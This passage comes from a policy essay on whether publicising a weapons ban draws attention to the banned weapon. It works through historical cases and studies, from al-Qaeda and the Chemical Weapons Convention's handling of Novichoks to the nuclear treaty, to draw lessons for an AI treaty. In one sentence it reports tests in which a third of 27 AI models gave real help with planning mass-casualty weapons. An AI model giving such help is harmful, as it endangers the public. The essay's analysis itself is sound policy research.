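There are other explanations for al-Qaeda's interest. George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, traced its interest in weapons of mass destruction to 1995, when the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway. Al-Qaeda also had a committee on such weapons from the early 1990s, and Osama bin Laden declared in 1998 that acquiring them was a religious duty. The group clearly wanted to kill on a large scale before the message, but it may not have settled on a method. Al-Zawahiri's account explains how germ weapons became one of the methods it considered.

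### Did public alarm create interest in bioterrorism?

Leitenberg writes that between 1995 and 2001, American officials and experts ran an extremely successful campaign to convince the public that a germ attack by terrorists was only a matter of time. He says they spoke as though terrorists could do whatever states could do, and greatly understated the difficulties. In his view their predictions were wrong, and were counterproductive because they "induced interest in BW [biological weapons] in the wrong audiences".

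Leitenberg's main example is a television appearance in November 1997 by William Cohen, then US secretary of defense. Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half its population. Leitenberg believes that al-Zawahiri's remark about the enemy refers to this broadcast. The Combating Terrorism Center says only that it might. In the message, al-Zawahiri mentions repeated expressions of concern, so Cohen may have been one of many people he was referring to.

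Leitenberg also shows that the government's actions poorly matched its alarm. Between October 1999 and March 2003, the Defense Department sold surplus laboratory equipment, including 199 incubators and 521 centrifuges, for about a tenth of its original cost, and middlemen resold some of it abroad. Cohen ran the department when the sales began, so his warnings might have raised interest in germ weapons while his department made the equipment cheaper.

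Harmouch does not address Leitenberg, but her history of al-Qaeda amounts to a reply. She writes that the group paid $1.5 million in Sudan in the 1990s for what it believed was uranium, and that its ambition began early and lasted. She credits American pressure, not a lack of will or ability, with preventing an attack. On this view, al-Qaeda had already decided to seek such weapons when officials warned about them, and the officials' vigilance saved lives.

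Al-Qaeda's attempt to buy uranium shows that it wanted weapons of mass destruction, but doesn't explain its later interest in germs. The two accounts are compatible if the ambition came first and the warnings helped direct it. The warnings seem not to have made germ weapons a priority, since al-Qaeda spent hundreds of times more on the uranium than on starting "Yogurt". It might also have turned to germ weapons without Cohen's warnings, in which case they only affected the timing.

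Aum Shinrikyo began trying to make germ weapons in 1990, before the campaign that Leitenberg describes. It had far more money than al-Qaeda's programme, but it failed too.

After 2001, the warnings grew much louder and the US government committed almost $30 billion to biodefence within four years. If alarm reliably produced attempts, there should also have been many more of them from then on. Peter Bergen reports in CTC Sentinel (2026) that jihadists in Iraq and Syria mostly used crude chemical weapons, such as chlorine bombs. He adds that a few people elsewhere tried to make the poison ricin, including plotters in Britain, Germany and India, but none managed to use it.

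That record is evidence against a large effect, but it isn't conclusive. Armies and intelligence services were hunting these groups throughout the period and may have prevented attempts that the warnings inspired. Researchers also disagree about what counts as an attempt. Harmouch describes the British case as a toxin laboratory, whereas Leitenberg reports that police found a handful of castor beans and government scientists found no ricin.

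Bergen agrees with Leitenberg that the alarm of those years was hype, but thinks warnings may now be justified because artificial intelligence and synthetic biology could remove barriers that defeated earlier terrorists. He finds today's warnings more credible partly because they come from leaders of the AI industry rather than politicians. That is a weak reason, since company leaders can exaggerate too. If the barriers are falling, Leitenberg's concern becomes more serious, because terrorists who hear the warnings would have a better chance of succeeding.

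### Bans that no known programme followed

People remember Ishii, the Soviet programme and al-Zawahiri because an attempt to develop weapons followed a ban or a warning. A ban that prompts no attempt gives people no such story to remember. Two bans on less familiar weapons help to correct for this selection bias.

In October 1995 states adopted a protocol against laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. At the time, the US Army was preparing to buy a rifle-mounted laser that could damage eyesight, and a Chinese state company was advertising a portable blinding laser at arms fairs. The Pentagon cancelled the American weapon that same month.

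The International Committee of the Red Cross had spent years explaining to governments what permanent blindness would do to soldiers and to the societies they returned to. Armies also expected cheap lasers to spread and be used against their own troops. They gave up little by accepting the ban, because the protocol still allowed lasers for measuring distance and guiding weapons, as well as dazzlers, which impair sight temporarily. Nobody has since documented a major new programme to blind soldiers permanently, although an outsider cannot easily tell a powerful dazzler from a blinding weapon.

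The other ban is the 1977 convention against hostile environmental modification, meaning the deliberate manipulation of natural processes as a weapon. Between 1967 and 1972, American aircraft flew more than 2,600 cloud-seeding missions over Southeast Asia to try to wash out North Vietnam's supply routes with heavier rain. Defense officials later told the Senate that rainfall might have risen by up to 30% in limited areas, but they could not show that the extra rain had greatly slowed the traffic.

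The operation caused a scandal when journalists exposed it, and the Senate called for a treaty in 1973. The United States and the Soviet Union then drafted one together. The method they gave up was unreliable and might harm friends as much as enemies, and they kept the right to seed clouds for peaceful purposes.

The convention's negotiators also published examples of what hostile modification might cause, including earthquakes, tsunamis, cyclones, altered ocean currents and damage to the ozone layer. These went far beyond anything the United States had attempted, and the list put them before every government in the world. No state is known to have started a programme to pursue them.

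In these bans, states publicly named weapons, and even listed frightening variations on them, without a visible rush to build them. That doesn't show that naming a weapon is always safe. Blinding lasers and rainmaking had limited military value, which fits CNAS's finding that states tend to accept bans on weapons they can do without. Nobody knew how to produce most of the effects on the environmental list, so its readers couldn't have acted on them. The governments most able to build either weapon already knew about it.

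The absence of a known programme does not prove that there was none. The Soviet Union hid its violation of the Biological Weapons Convention until a scientist defected in 1989, so a historian in the early 1980s could have listed that convention among the bans that no weapons programme had followed. The use of blinding weapons would be harder to hide, because the victims would survive, but research on them could remain secret.

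### How much these cases prove

These cases cannot show how often banning a weapon or warning about it leads to attempts to build it. The familiar ones attract attention because a programme followed, and the two comparison cases are useful here because none did. To estimate the rate, a researcher would have to list weapons that were banned or warned about, regardless of what happened next, and compare them with similar weapons that nobody had banned or publicised.

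A single case can still explain one decision if someone recorded the reasons at the time. Al-Zawahiri did, and his message makes it likely that public warnings drew al-Qaeda's attention to germ weapons, though the group might have become interested in them anyway. There is no comparable record of Ishii's reasoning, and the Soviet decision has better explanations than the treaty.

These cases give little reason to think that naming a weapon in a ban makes states with their own weapons scientists more likely to pursue it. Nearly all such states already have the idea (k is close to 1 in the simple model). The Soviet case also suggests that false signs of cheating can do more damage than naming the weapon.

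The evidence is stronger for groups that have a violent aim but little expertise and have not chosen a method. So far, these groups have lacked the means to do much with the idea. None of these cases shows a warning prompting a group that was both new to the idea and able to carry it out, but groups of that kind may become more common. Bergen cites tests by Tech Against Terrorism in which a third of 27 AI models gave real help with planning or making a weapon for a mass-casualty attack.

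## What studies of other bans have measured

Weapons programmes are rare and secret. Researchers have much better data on rules and warnings that reach many ordinary people, because they can count web searches, app downloads or felled trees. These acts are far easier than building an advanced AI system, but some of the motives may be the same.

### Searches for a banned drug

Mephedrone is a stimulant that websites sold legally in Britain, often as plant food, until the government outlawed it on 16 April 2010. In *Virtually a drug scare*, Forsyth (2012) used Google search data to track public interest in the drug from November 2009, when newspapers first blamed a death on it, until a year after the ban. Searches about buying mephedrone peaked when news sites were reporting deaths, not when the ban began. Forsyth counted 18 alleged deaths in the news, and the ones that attracted the most traffic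 turned out to be false alarms.

This resembles al-Zawahiri's account, in which he said that public warnings drew his attention and did not mention the treaties. But advertisements for mephedrone sometimes appeared automatically beside the news reports, so a reader could learn about the drug and where to get it on the same page. Researchers also cannot tell from search data whether someone is a buyer or a worried parent, and Google publishes relative interest, not the number of people searching.

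Some buyers may have hurried to get the drug before the ban. Search Engine Watch's *Tracking Search Habits* reported that searches about buying it rose in the months before it became illegal, and some users stockpiled it. The deaths, the political debate and the approaching deadline all fell within a few months, so the search data can't show how much each contributed to the rise.

In July 2010, three months after the UK banned mephedrone, researchers surveyed people at two South London dance clubs. Lancaster University's *Mephedrone still popular one year after ban* (2012) reports that 27% had taken mephedrone or planned to take it that evening, more than for any other drug. A year later it was even more popular. Because both surveys came after the ban, they can't establish whether it raised or lowered use, and clubbers are not typical of the population. Elsewhere, some people who had only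 been experimenting with the drug stopped, but the ban failed to deter many committed users, who could buy from street dealers.

### Getting round a block in China

On 29 September 2014, three days after protests began in Hong Kong, the Chinese government suddenly blocked Instagram. People in mainland China could then reach it only with a tool such as a virtual private network (VPN), which routes a connection through a computer abroad. Political scientists sampled 419,279 Instagram posts with a mainland location. In that sample, the number of people posting each day fell from 6,368 before the block to 3,376 afterwards. The block worked in the sense that it attracted no new users to Instagram.

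But 53% of users kept using the blocked service, and many of them seem to have acquired a VPN to do so, which also gave them access to every other blocked site. One VPN app rose overnight from 1,229th to sixth among iPhone downloads in China. New Twitter accounts from the mainland jumped by more than 600% that day, and views of blocked Chinese-language Wikipedia pages, including some about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown, rose sharply.

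The block is a better explanation for this rise than the protests. A crisis can send people around the firewall without any new block, as Chang, Hobbs and colleagues (2020) found in *COVID-19 Increased Censorship Circumvention and Access to Sensitive Topics in China*. But in 2014, Twitter use on the mainland did not jump during the first two days of protest, and it did not jump in Hong Kong, where Instagram remained available. Few people attach a location to their posts, and those who do may be unusual, but the app downloads and page views also suggest that the block caused the rise.

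Most of the new Twitter users wanted to keep a habit, not to rebel. About 80% of the accounts they first followed belonged to entertainers, artists or sports figures. But the tool they used to keep that habit also gave them access to other blocked sites. The researchers expect this effect mainly when a ban is sudden, the banned thing has no good substitute and people run little risk of punishment. A sudden ban on a popular AI model might likewise teach its users how to get models illegally, including more dangerous ones, but a ban on a system that nobody has built yet would not disrupt any habits.

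The Chinese data also show that a modest obstacle can work well. By a rough estimate, 0.026% of mainland internet users posted on Twitter each day before the Instagram block, compared with 1.7% in Hong Kong. Most people didn't bother to get a VPN, although VPNs were not very hard to get and the government did not punish people for using them.

### Do forbidden things become more attractive?

Psychologists have tested reactance mostly with age ratings and warning labels. *Effects of Media Ratings on Children and Adolescents* (Gosselt, De Jong and Van Hoof, 2012) lists nine earlier experiments. In seven, a label made films, programmes, music or games more attractive to at least some participants. In a typical experiment, Bushman and Stack (1996) gave 360 American students short descriptions of twelve invented films and printed the warnings in capital letters surrounded by asterisks.

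Because real packaging has large pictures and small labels, Gosselt and colleagues showed 657 Dutch pupils, aged 9 to 11 or 13 to 15, the covers of real DVDs and games. They varied whether each cover carried the usual symbols for age limits, violence, sex and bad language. The symbols did not make the products more attractive. The only earlier experiment with real covers, from 1992, had found that labels about explicit lyrics made albums less attractive.

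The prominence of the warning may explain much of the difference. If so, a clause deep inside a treaty would provoke little reactance, while a highly publicized campaign for the treaty might provoke more. The effect also varies by sex. In their 2003 meta-analysis, Bushman and Cantor found an average effect of 0.25 among male participants and 0.003, or practically nothing, among female participants.

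More recent work on trigger warnings, which alert people to distressing material, is also inconclusive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings* (Bridgland, Jones and Bellet, 2023) combined the available experiments, of which there were 12 according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Caution*. The warnings either did not affect whether people looked at the material or, in some circumstances, made them more likely to look.

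Bridgland then led a study outside the laboratory. According to The Independent, 261 people aged 17 to 25 kept a diary for a week, noting each trigger warning they saw and whether they then viewed the material. Bridgland concluded that warnings seem to create a "forbidden fruit" effect for many people. But a diary can't show whether participants would have viewed the material without a warning. Flinders University's *Curiosity killed the trigger warning* (2025) draws the milder conclusion that such warnings may do no obvious harm but may not help much either.

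*Warning* (Erev, Aharonov Majar and colleagues, 2026) proposes a reason why only some warnings backfire. A warning makes people think about the act it warns against. This changes little if they would probably have thought of it anyway, but if they wouldn't, the warning can immediately make the act more common. Tests using risky clicks on a screen supported this prediction. Similarly, in the simple model described earlier, bans do the most harm when few capable actors already have the idea.

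The same paper predicted a slower effect, which its experiments also supported. When a risky act usually brings a gain and rarely causes a loss, people who try it learn to ignore the warning. AI developers might do the same if they repeatedly ignored a warning and nothing went wrong. But they have much more to lose than someone clicking on a screen in an experiment, and they can study a risk before taking it.

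The effect of a warning can also change over time. *Warnings of Adverse Side Effects Can Backfire Over Time* (2013) reports experiments on advertisements that praised a product, with or without a warning about side effects. People who chose immediately bought less if they had seen the warning. When they chose two weeks later, or when delivery was three months away, those who had seen the warning bought more. States negotiate treaties over years, so initial fear of a banned system could fade in the same way. But the buyers had also read about the product's benefits, which a treaty need not mention.

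When a message annoys people, the consequences are usually modest. *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025), a set of meta-analyses, found a correlation of −0.23 between anger at a message and persuasion, so anger accounts for about 5% of the variation in persuasion. People who remain unpersuaded do not necessarily do what the message forbids. In *Words that trigger*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) pooled research on health messages with 10,658 participants. They describe past findings on reactance and persuasion as inconsistent.

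### Cutting trees before a rule applies

The behavior of landowners in North Carolina is stronger evidence that people act early to escape a rule. The US Endangered Species Act makes it illegal to damage the habitat of a protected animal, but an owner may clear suitable land before the animal arrives. The red-cockaded woodpecker usually nests in pines more than 70 years old. Under 1985 guidelines, an owner with the birds on their land had to protect 60 to 300 acres for each colony. Estimates of the lost timber income for a 200-acre site ranged from $30,000 to $200,000.

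Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, examined data on more than 1,000 forest plots from 1984 to 1990. Owners were more likely to cut their trees, and cut them at a younger age, the closer their plots were to woodpeckers. Zhang, in *Endangered Species and Timber Harvesting*, found the same tendency.

This design is better than a comparison of searches before and after a ban, because it compares owners who faced different risks at the same time. Lueck and Michael also limited their sample to land that could suit the bird, in an area where no other endangered species affected owners' decisions. Owners near woodpeckers might still have differed from the rest in some unmeasured way.

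Lueck and Michael (2004), in *Forest Management under the Endangered Species Act*, a draft paper, found little evidence that early cutting continued in the 1990s. By then the government had made the rule less costly for owners. A draft manual in 1992 roughly halved the acreage of old pine they had to protect, and from 1995 owners who looked after an agreed number of birds could avoid further restrictions. These changes are a plausible explanation, though the timing alone doesn't prove it. *Anti-Conservation Incentives* (2007), published by the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours deregulation, calls four studies of such behaviour "powerful evidence" that the Act may harm species on private land. The finding for the 1990s suggests more narrowly that owners clear land early when waiting could cost them a lot.

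An earlier analysis, *Preemptive Habitat Destruction and the Endangered Species Act* (Michael, 1998), found that among private owners, only industrial ones responded to the threat of regulation. Of the owners in these studies, industrial owners most resemble an AI company, since both plan years ahead and manage an expensive asset for profit.

They could also sell the timber they cut early, whereas an AI developer would gain little by hurrying if a treaty banned possession too.

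### Reading less after learning about surveillance

In June 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that the US National Security Agency was monitoring internet use on a huge scale. In *Chilling Effects*, Penney asked whether the news made people avoid Wikipedia articles on sensitive subjects. Penney chose articles matching a US government list of terrorism-related terms and compared their traffic before and after the news, over 32 months in all.

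Techdirt's *The Chilling Effect Of Mass Surveillance Quantified* reports that average traffic fell by 526,614 views a month, or about 19.5%, which implies a drop from roughly 2.7 million monthly views to 2.2 million. Citizen Lab's *Chilling Effects* (2016), a summary from the research group where Penney was a fellow, reports a fall of nearly 30%, and an even larger one for the topics people considered most private.

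The Standard's *Traffic to Wikipedia terrorism entries plunged after Snowden revelations, study finds* reports that views of articles about US security forces, which readers had less reason to avoid, fell much less than views of terrorism articles. This suggests that declining interest in terrorism doesn't fully explain the drop. Earlier researchers had found only a 5% drop in Google searches for sensitive terms, so the size of the effect depends heavily on what one measures.

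These encyclopaedia articles on terrorism were legal to read, but people seem to have avoided them because they thought someone might be watching. This supports the idea that detection deters even without a new penalty. However, the page counts don't show who stayed away. Most readers of such articles are students, journalists or curious members of the public, and a committed terrorist may have used another source. Publicity about monitoring AI research could similarly deter honest safety researchers before it deters anyone running a secret project.

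### From cheap acts to expensive projects

The results on reactance probably overstate its influence on large AI developers. Curiosity or defiance can easily lead someone to spend seconds on a search or an evening on an age-restricted film, but building an advanced AI system requires chips and the cooperation of engineers and investors. The results may be a better guide to hobbyists who modify models that someone else has already built.

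Most people who looked up mephedrone presumably never took it, and most people who read about a forbidden AI capability will do nothing with it. The risk comes from the rare reader who has the means to act and had not thought of the idea. The evidence on attention averages over thousands of ordinary people, so it provides almost no information about that reader.

There are too few AI developers to measure a small effect on them directly. Suppose a ban raised the chance that each capable actor would try to build a banned system from 10% to 11%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard, a researcher would need about 15,000 actors under the ban and 15,000 without one. With only 20 in each group, the ban would have to raise the chance to almost 50% for the researcher to be as likely to detect it.

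Clubbers, readers and forest owners were not racing one another, so studies of them can't show whether a ban makes a state suspect that its rival is ahead or reassures it that the rival has stopped. The studies also can't measure the danger of including technical detail in a ban, because forest owners, for example, already knew how to cut down a pine.

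## Chemical weapons: banning a purpose and publishing a partial list

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, offers better evidence on technical detail than studies of drugs or forests. Its drafters wrote the ban in general terms and put the chemistry in separate public lists for inspectors. For more than twenty years those lists left out a group of exceptionally toxic nerve agents, partly because Western governments did not want to publicise them.

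### A ban that needs no list

Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention defines a chemical weapon by what its owner means to do with it. A toxic chemical, or an ingredient for making one, counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds a type and quantity that fit that purpose. A chemical is toxic if its action on life processes can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals, wherever the chemical comes from. The permitted purposes are peaceful work such as farming and medicine, protection against chemical weapons, military uses that do not rely on toxicity, and law enforcement. The treaty's inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), publishes the text.

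Arms control lawyers call this a general purpose criterion, a rule that forbids everything in a field except what serves permitted purposes. A waterworks may keep tonnes of chlorine to disinfect drinking water, but it becomes a chemical weapon when a soldier loads it into a bomb, even though chlorine is on none of the Convention's lists. The condition about quantity gives inspectors something to check besides the owner's word, because a laboratory that tests gas masks needs very little nerve agent.

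A would-be poisoner learns almost nothing from Article II, since everybody knows that some chemicals kill. The rule also doesn't go out of date. Crowley, Shang and Dando's *Preventing chemical weapons as sciences converge* quotes a 1994 assessment that "even toxic chemicals whose existence is not yet known are covered".

Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention works the same way. It forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs and toxins of types and in quantities that have no protective or other peaceful justification, and it doesn't name any germ. The Soviet programme showed, though, that general wording does not make up for a lack of inspectors.

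A ban by purpose is also only as clear as its list of permitted purposes. Crowley and colleagues report that members of the Chemical Weapons Convention disagree about what its exemption for law enforcement allows. In October 2002, Russian security forces ended a theatre siege in Moscow by filling the building with an aerosol of anaesthetics, which killed 125 of the 900 hostages. The American ambassador to the OPCW warned in 2018 that some states might be developing such chemicals for war and presenting the work as law enforcement.

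### What the lists are for

An inspector who visits a factory can identify the chemicals but not what their owners intend to do with them. The Convention therefore has an annex with three public lists, called schedules, of chemicals that members must declare and open to inspection. According to the annex (OPCW, 2019), the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons".

According to *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020), Schedule 1 lists chemicals with few or no uses except as weapons or as ingredients for them. Schedules 2 and 3 list chemicals that also have considerable peaceful uses, and industry uses those in Schedule 3 widely.

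The strictest duties apply to Schedule 1 chemicals. A state that runs a small plant to make them for permitted purposes must give the OPCW the plant's location and a detailed description. It must report other laboratories that hold these chemicals, declare each year's planned work in advance and admit inspectors. Laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year in total for research or medicine are exempt. Many governments copy the schedules into their export controls, so customs officers and exporters can use the lists to identify which orders to question.

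Schedule 1 still publicly identifies the poisons governments consider most useful as weapons, so it creates what Bostrom calls an attention hazard. The hazard was probably modest when the treaty opened for signature in 1993. As Crowley and colleagues point out, the entries came from past state weapons programmes, which had already been written about extensively.

### The agents that governments left out

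Novichoks are several families of nerve agents that the Soviet Union developed in secret during the Cold War. Costanzi and Koblentz write that Western governments knew about them by the 1990s but did not try to add them to the schedules during the negotiations. Those governments feared exposing their intelligence sources, and feared that publicising a new class of nerve agent would help others acquire it. Because they had both motives, the episode is only partly a test of the advertising effect.

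The agents were illegal as weapons from the day the treaty took effect. Any member that kept them as weapons had to declare them like any other chemical weapon. Britain later accused Russia of hiding a development programme that dated from the 1970s. Leaving the agents off the list removed only the routine duty to report permitted work, such as research on antidotes.

The chemistry stayed out of print until Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist and whistleblower from the Soviet programme, described it in his 2008 book *State Secrets*. The following April, officials from the Australia Group, a set of countries that coordinate their export controls on chemical and biological materials, were due to meet in London. Before the meeting, in a confidential cable that WikiLeaks later published, *Australia Group* (2009), the US State Department told the American delegation to avoid any substantive discussion of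 the book. If someone else mentioned it, the delegates were to report this, claim to know little about the matter and suggest that it was "best left to experts in capitals".

The department took a different view of other public information, arguing elsewhere in the cable that export controls on chemical spectra, the measurements chemists use to identify substances, were pointless because several public databases already contained them. It presumably thought official discussion of the book would add something to what was in print. Mirzayanov was one man making claims that Russia denied, and an American diplomat who discussed them seriously would have given readers a reason to believe them.

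On 4 March 2018, attackers in the English city of Salisbury used a Novichok to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter Yulia. Both survived. On 30 June, in nearby Amesbury, Dawn Sturgess sprayed herself from a discarded perfume bottle containing the same agent and died eight days later. Britain blamed Russia, which denied involvement. A public inquiry found that the poison in the bottle came from Russia and was most likely from the batch used in Salisbury, according to Chemistry World's *Public inquiry into death of Dawn Sturgess from Novichok poisoning concludes*.

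After the attacks, governments could no longer hope to keep the agents obscure. In October 2018, Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding two large families of Novichoks to Schedule 1. Russia replied with five proposals of its own. One covered a different class of poisons the United States had studied during the Cold War but never made into weapons. Russia blocked the joint proposal for a time, then dropped the most disputed of its own. In November 2019, the members adopted the remaining proposals by consensus. The new entries took effect on 7 June 2020 and were the first change to the schedules since the treaty began.

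The process itself spread information. The OPCW did not disclose the details of Russia's proposals, but they came out when the US Department of Commerce asked companies how the additions would affect legitimate business, which it could hardly do without telling them what the additions were.

Kelle (2022) observes in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* that the OPCW's official documents generally avoided the word "novichok". The amended annex does not use it either. Leaving out the popular name protects no technical secret, because the annex describes the chemicals themselves. The choice may have had more to do with diplomacy, since Russia denied ever having made such agents.

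### What silence bought

Silence about Novichoks could not have stopped Russia, which had inherited the scientists and the knowledge. It could only have affected states and groups that did not already know about the agents, and there is little sign that it stopped any of them. The chemistry has been in print since Mirzayanov's book came out in 2008 and on an official list since 2020, but no terrorist group is publicly known to have made Novichoks, either before the book or since.

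A group that wanted a nerve agent could also choose an older one, such as the one Aum Shinrikyo used in Tokyo. Alvira (2022) warns in *Bringing “Novichok” nerve agents under control* that Russia may not be the only country interested in Novichoks, but names no other. The benefit of silence therefore looks small, though nobody can count any attempts it prevented.

The case for silence was stronger before the book came out in 2008. Until then, a new entry in Schedule 1 would have revealed chemistry that few people outside the Soviet programme and some intelligence agencies knew. Afterwards, an entry would mainly have confirmed that the book was right.

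That confirmation still had some value to a reader deciding whether to spend money on the idea. Kelle's chapter on the amendment is subtitled "from speculation to scientific fact", though even now some of the speculation may be incorrect. Mirzayanov reported that the agents were extraordinarily toxic, but Costanzi and Koblentz cite recent computer calculations that disagree with his figures.

### What silence cost

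Leaving these chemicals off the list most clearly weakened inspection. McLeish writes in *Use of novichok agents* that from June 2020, when the listing took effect, any state with an existing laboratory that held them had 30 days to declare it, and an inspection was to follow as soon as possible. For the previous 23 years, the OPCW had no routine way to learn which laboratories were working with them.

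Some of that information may be permanently lost. States did not have to declare sites they had dismantled before the new entries took effect. In March 2018 Britain accused Russia of the Salisbury attack, and a month later Russia announced that it would demolish the research centre at Shikhany where, according to former Soviet scientists, the Novichok work began. An earlier listing might have put the site's activities on record, if Russia had declared them honestly.

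The omission also weakened trade controls. The Australia Group added ingredients for Novichoks to its export control list only after the Salisbury attack. Until then, exporters had little reason to question an order for a chemical that no list connected with weapons, and the governments that could have warned them were avoiding the subject.

It is less clear that silence left people unprepared to detect the poison. British officials identified the Salisbury agent within eight days, and the OPCW's laboratories confirmed their result the following month, so at least one government had evidently prepared in private. Other countries might have needed much longer, or missed the poison altogether. In April 2020, Costanzi and Koblentz were still urging the OPCW to update its database of chemical measurements, train its inspectors and prepare its partner laboratories to test for the new entries.

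The harm to medical care is harder to establish. Nerve agent poisoning can resemble an opiate overdose, so a crew that has never heard of the agent may suspect drugs. Bevan Brittan's *Dawn Sturgess inquiry final report published* (2025), a law firm's summary, reports that this confusion did not affect the treatment of Sturgess or her partner, Charlie Rowley, who survived. According to Coast FM, the inquiry judged that only specialist medics had needed training before the Salisbury attack, but that more people should have been trained after it. The inquiry also found that Sturgess's condition was "unsurvivable" from a very early stage.

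Her family thought the public health response had been deficient, as Payne (2025) reports in *Dawn Sturgess family statement in full following release of inquiry report*. But Novichok had been in the news for more than three months by the time she fell ill, so the treaty's failure to name it cannot explain much of what went wrong that summer. In a larger attack, or in a country without Britain's expertise, many people could have died because doctors did not know about the agent.

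### Whether to list more

The amended schedules were soon out of date. On 20 August 2020, about ten weeks after the change took effect, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight from Siberia. German, French and Swedish laboratories found a Novichok in samples taken from him. The OPCW reported that the agent resembled chemicals in two of the new entries but was not listed.

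Costanzi and Koblentz had pointed out such a gap four months earlier. Two of the new entries covered large families of Novichoks, but another named a single chemical and left out its close relatives. They called the omission a loophole and recommended listing the whole family, along with another family that Mirzayanov had described. According to Alvira, the agent used on Navalny apparently came from the branch that the amendment had mostly missed.

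In *Next Steps in Expanding the Chemical Weapons Convention Schedules*, a statement to the OPCW's members, Costanzi (2022) argued that entries should describe families of chemicals wherever possible, because a family can include chemicals that nobody has made yet. He also wanted to list the ingredients, which the 2019 amendment had left out. Many of these have legitimate uses, so he asked states to choose entries that would burden industry as little as possible.

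The main objection to longer lists, which originally kept Novichoks off them, is that a new entry reveals to proliferators what experts fear and may also show a careful reader what lies just outside the rule. Describing a whole family of chemicals reduces this second problem and reveals less about which member would make the best weapon. The benefit is smaller if drafters name particular chemicals as examples, as they did in 2019. A list of ingredients is more sensitive because it comes closer to practical help, but customs officers can use it most directly.

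Costanzi and Koblentz have the better argument about agents already described in the open literature. The ban already applies to these agents, and listing them adds duties that inspectors can enforce. The argument is weaker when a poison is known to only one laboratory or intelligence agency, because listing it would reveal it to everyone else.

Longer lists are also harder to use. Some entries describe families with an unlimited number of members. Kelle notes that a chemist can usually tell whether a substance belongs to one of these families, but an ordinary official probably cannot. Costanzi and Koblentz have proposed software that would let a customs officer look up a chemical without knowing any chemistry. Kelle supports such tools but doubts that lists can ever keep up, and he urged states to reaffirm the general ban at their 2023 review conference.

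States have shown little hurry to extend the schedules. The agenda in the OPCW's *Report of the Thirtieth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2025) has 28 items, including one on emerging technologies, but none on changing the schedules.

An accusation in February 2026 tested the general ban instead. Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden announced that their laboratories had found a toxin from South American dart frogs in samples from the body of Alexei Navalny, who had died in a Russian prison two years earlier. They reported Russia to the OPCW for breaking the Convention, according to PBS's *Russia poisoned opposition leader Alexei Navalny with dart frog toxin*. Russia maintains that he died of natural causes. It also argues that the toxin falls outside the Convention and that the OPCW therefore has no authority to consider the matter, according to the Kyiv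 Post's *‘Absurd Insinuations’*.

The toxin is not on any of the schedules, but Russia's legal argument is weak. Article II covers any chemical that can kill through its action on life processes, regardless of origin, and killing a prisoner is not a permitted purpose. If the five countries are right about what happened, the poison was a chemical weapon. The dispute shows a drawback of publishing a partial list beside a general ban, since a government under suspicion can treat the list as the whole rule.

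The five countries said Russia had also broken the Biological Weapons Convention, which covers toxins too, but the Lieber Institute's *The Alleged Poisoning of Alexei Navalny* (2026) points out that they pursued the case only under the chemical treaty. That treaty has an organisation with laboratories and inspectors to which they could take their complaint. In July, Britain sanctioned two Russian research staff over the toxin, according to The Jerusalem Post's *UK sanctions Russians involved with chemical weapons that killed Navalny*.

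### How much detail a ban needs

The Convention separates what to ban from what to publish, two questions that drafters often treat as one. The ban can use broad language that covers future inventions without hinting at which are most promising. Drafters can decide what to publish by asking who would use each detail. Listing a chemical is worth the risk if the entry would lead an inspector to look for it or an exporter to refuse an order, but not if it only provides a frightening example.

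Whether a chemical should be listed publicly can change with time. Western governments had a reasonable case for keeping Novichoks off a public list in 1993, when the chemistry was secret. By 2009 the chemistry was in a book that anyone could buy, and listing Novichoks then would have given the OPCW about a decade of declarations that it never received. Governments could have reconsidered when the book appeared, but they did so only after two poisonings.

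States that feared publicity could also have prepared more laboratories and hospitals through confidential channels, rather than publishing everything or pretending not to know. The OPCW has rules for handling confidential information, and it has never released its scientific advisers' report on new nerve agents. As in Ding's model of AI laboratories, telling defenders privately provides much of the protection with less publicity.

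Confidential sharing has limits in an organisation with 193 members, including Russia, which inherited the Novichok programme. A secret schedule also cannot bind companies, because a manufacturer cannot declare a chemical without knowing it is listed. Nuclear secrecy relies on controlling scarce materials, but most poisons do not require such materials. An AI treaty could borrow the Convention's split between a general ban and a partial list, but its drafters would first have to agree on which purposes to permit.

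## Nuclear weapons: controlling materials and classifying designs

Nobody can build a nuclear weapon without enriched uranium or plutonium, and making either takes a large industrial plant. Governments have therefore been able to ban nuclear weapons by name and write detailed rules only for materials and equipment. They have also tried to keep weapon designs secret, with mixed results.

### A ban on an object everyone knew about

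The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to receive, make or otherwise acquire "nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices", according to the text published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). The treaty defines neither term. Every government had known about the bomb since Hiroshima, so naming it in the treaty did not give any of them the idea of building one.

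The Chemical Weapons Convention allows toxic chemicals for peaceful purposes, but the NPT makes no such exception for nuclear explosives. A member without nuclear weapons may not build a nuclear device even to dig a canal. This makes sense because the same device could destroy a city. Article V instead promised such members a share in the benefits of any peaceful explosions. India, which never joined, called its first test in May 1974 a peaceful nuclear explosion.

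The treaty's brief wording does not specify when research becomes manufacture, so a state can learn a lot about weapons and still deny that it has broken the rule.

The NPT deals with this partly by tracking nuclear material. Under Article III, members without nuclear weapons must accept International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks, called safeguards, on all the fissionable material in their peaceful nuclear work. Inspectors compare a state's records with what they find on site to detect missing material. The rules for these checks can be public without revealing how to turn the material into a bomb.

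The treaty also leaves out the details of inspection, which each state settles with the IAEA. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* cites this as a precedent for moving technical limits out of a treaty's main text. That draft is the proposed AI treaty whose Article VIII was discussed earlier. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that wants to stop the development of superintelligence.

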